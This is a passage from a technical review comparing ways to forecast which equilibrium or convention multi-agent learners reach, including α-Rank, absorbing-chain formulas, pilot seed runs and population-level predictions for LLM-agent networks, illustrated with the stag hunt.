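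(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where α measures how strongly copying depends on payoffs. These probabilities define a random process over combinations of actions, and α-Rank reports the share of time the process spends at each.

The starting point has no effect on these shares, so this answers a different question from the walk. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3, the ratio of time at hare to time at stag is e^(2(m−1)α). With m = 50 and α = 0.1, values that Omidshafiei and colleagues use in their examples, the populations spend about 18,000 times as long at hare as at stag. α-Rank therefore resembles stochastic stability and has the same weakness when used to forecast a training run of limited length.

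When α is very large, every improving mutant takes over, so all improving moves become equally likely. Omidshafiei and colleagues prefer equal probabilities because they stay the same when an agent's payoffs are rescaled. The weights that Hakim and colleagues use depend on the scale of the payoffs.

### Exact probabilities for one class of learners

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) derives exact probabilities for agents that keep their policies fixed for a phase while they estimate each action's value, as the agents of Martucci and colleagues do. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if that policy is already a best reply, and otherwise picks a new one by a fixed random rule.

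If the estimates are accurate, the next set of policies depends only on the current one. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between sets of policies that are not equilibria, and R the probabilities of moving from those to each equilibrium. The chances of ending at each equilibrium are then

(I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The row sums of (I − Q)⁻¹ give the expected number of policy updates before the agents settle.

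Suppose two such agents play the stag hunt, and an agent that should switch does so half the time. If one hunts stag and the other hare, both should switch. With probability 1/4 only the stag hunter switches and they settle on hare, and with probability 1/4 only the hare hunter switches and they settle on stag. Otherwise they are still mismatched and update again. Each equilibrium therefore has a 50% chance from a mismatched start, and the agents need two updates on average.

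For these agents, the formula is guaranteed to hold if the policies are certain to reach an equilibrium eventually and the phases are long enough for accurate estimates. The guarantee covers only a fixed, finite number of phases, because over an unlimited number even rare estimation errors could change the probabilities. Altabaa and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of four phase lengths in a small cooperative game, but they recorded how often the agents played optimally, which does not directly test the predicted probabilities.

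### One game, several forecasts

In the stag hunt, the predicted chance of ending at stag depends on how the walk chooses among improving moves. If the four pairs of actions are equally likely starting points, both players start at stag a quarter of the time, both start at hare a quarter of the time, and they mismatch half the time. If all improving moves are equally likely, half the mismatches end at stag, so the overall chance of ending there is 50%. In a mismatch, the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and its partner would gain 1. If moves are weighted by these gains, only a quarter of the mismatches end at stag, and the overall chance is 37.5%.

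Continuous learners reach stag less often, from 8% to 20% of uniformly random starts, depending on the rule. The different starting points explain only part of the gap. If each learner starts 99% certain of one action, with the four pairs again equally likely, every mismatched pair ends at hare under all four continuous rules compared earlier, because the stag hunter falls below the 3/4 threshold before its partner rises above it. Only the pairs that start with both learners favoring stag end there, which is 25% of the total. In the walk, chance decides where a mismatched pair ends, so some of them also reach stag.

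| Method or learners | Starting point | Forecast for stag |
|---|---|---|
| Walk with equally likely improving moves | Four pairs of actions, equally likely | 50% |
| Altabaa and colleagues' formula | Four pairs of actions, equally likely | 50% |
| Walk weighted by payoff gain | Four pairs of actions, equally likely | 37.5% |
| Continuous learners | The same four pairs, each agent 99% certain | 25% |
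| Continuous learners | Uniformly random probabilities | 8% to 20% |
| α-Rank, m = 50 and α = 0.1 | Makes no difference | Less than 0.01% of the time |

Each figure is correct for some kind of agent. For example, 37.5% is right for two agents that revise one at a time, if the one with three times as much to gain is three times as likely to revise first. Before using one of these methods, a developer should therefore check that its rule for which agent changes, and when, matches the training algorithm.

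### Pilot runs

The obvious alternative is to train the agents many times from different random seeds and count the outcomes. This requires no theory of the learning rule, but it takes a lot of runs. If a fifth of the pilot runs end at stag, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is:

| Pilot runs | Runs ending at stag | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
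| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 19% to 21% |

Ten runs could not rule out any of the forecasts from 8% to 50% in the previous table. A hundred would rule out both versions of the walk, but distinguishing the replicator dynamics (16%) from the softmax policy gradient (20%) would take about a thousand. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

Small samples are especially weak evidence that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never appears in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true frequency is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Lerer and Peysakhovich saw no stag equilibrium in 40 runs, so the bound is 7%. Tang and colleagues ran each method three times on their grid, so the bound on cooperation is 63% for the methods that never cooperated.

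Pilot runs also have to use the same batch size, exploration schedule and training length as the real run, since each can change the outcome. Omidshafiei and colleagues doubt that even many trials reveal much in complicated games, where play can be chaotic and an observer may not be able to tell whether it has settled. Even an accurate estimate of how often each outcome occurs leaves the result of a single run uncertain. A developer who trains only once can predict the result better from that run's actual starting point than from the average over seeds. In simple games, the developer can make this prediction using the constants of motion that Panageas and Piliouras used.

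### Small populations and single agents

Developers can also save money by testing fewer agents, but a small trial can predict the wrong convention. Flint and colleagues found that individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", while populations favoured "gay" only if they had six or more members, so a trial with four agents would have predicted the wrong word for a larger population. For two other pairs of words, small Llama populations agreed but large ones increasingly failed to.

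Testing a single agent's first choice is cheaper still, but as Flint Ashery and colleagues stress, it can miss a bias that forms in the group. Flint and colleagues instead used their measurements of an agent's response to every possible memory to calculate what a very large population would do. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j, then

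dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

Solving this equation with agents' memories initially empty predicts which word wins. It also explains the failures to agree on "less" or "more", because consensus on either word is unstable in a large Llama population. The simulated populations used the same measured responses as the equation, so their agreement with it mainly confirms the mathematics. The evidence that these responses describe the real model comes from a separate comparison, in which simulated agents closely matched populations that queried the language model directly.

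The method is practical because two words allow only 1,365 possible memories. With ten words there would be about ten billion.

### Forecasts checked against real populations

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) compared such forecasts with full language-model populations. The 1,000 agents decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Agents could not undo a share, so the experiment tested the spread of a behaviour rather than a choice between two conventions, but the spread had tipping points too.

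Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m, k), the chance that a single agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have done so. The agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k))…(1 − f(m, k)).

With this as input, a standard theory of cascades predicted how far each of four posts would spread on three kinds of network, and what fraction of the network had to share a post initially to set off a large cascade. The predictions were close, but two posts spread slightly more easily than predicted, one more so than the other.

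Forecasts that ignored how many contacts each agent had did much worse. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, forecasts that averaged over this difference were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on the final share of agents that had shared the post.

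The good forecasts took about two million queries per post. Since an agent makes at most one decision per contact, a full run with 1,000 agents and about six contacts each takes at most about 6,000 queries, so two million queries would be enough for more than 300 full runs. Measuring the responses is therefore mainly useful to a developer who wants forecasts for many networks or for much larger populations. The agents also had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so Baumann and Starnini expected close agreement. Agents with memories or different personas would need many more measurements.

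A stricter test fixes the forecasting method before collecting the data. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) did this for groups of 16 and 64 agents that repeatedly updated their opinions on 24 new statements. Itkin made the forecasts using simple statistical models of how an agent changes its mind, fitted to earlier groups. In earlier tests, including agents' past opinions seemed to have opposite effects on the forecasts for the two language models, Gemma and Qwen. The new test did not confirm this for forecasts made from the initial state.

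Itkin also reanalysed 9,455 published runs and found that knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but the benefit for group forecasts varied. A model that predicts the next opinion well can still mispredict the group, because a group forecast builds each round on the model's earlier predictions, and errors can accumulate.

Past opinions became useful for forecasting the Qwen groups once the first three rounds were known. But a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds still beat the more detailed model of who influenced whom, even after Itkin adjusted the detailed model to the same rounds. A developer who can observe the start of a run should therefore try a simple extrapolation before building a detailed model of the agents.
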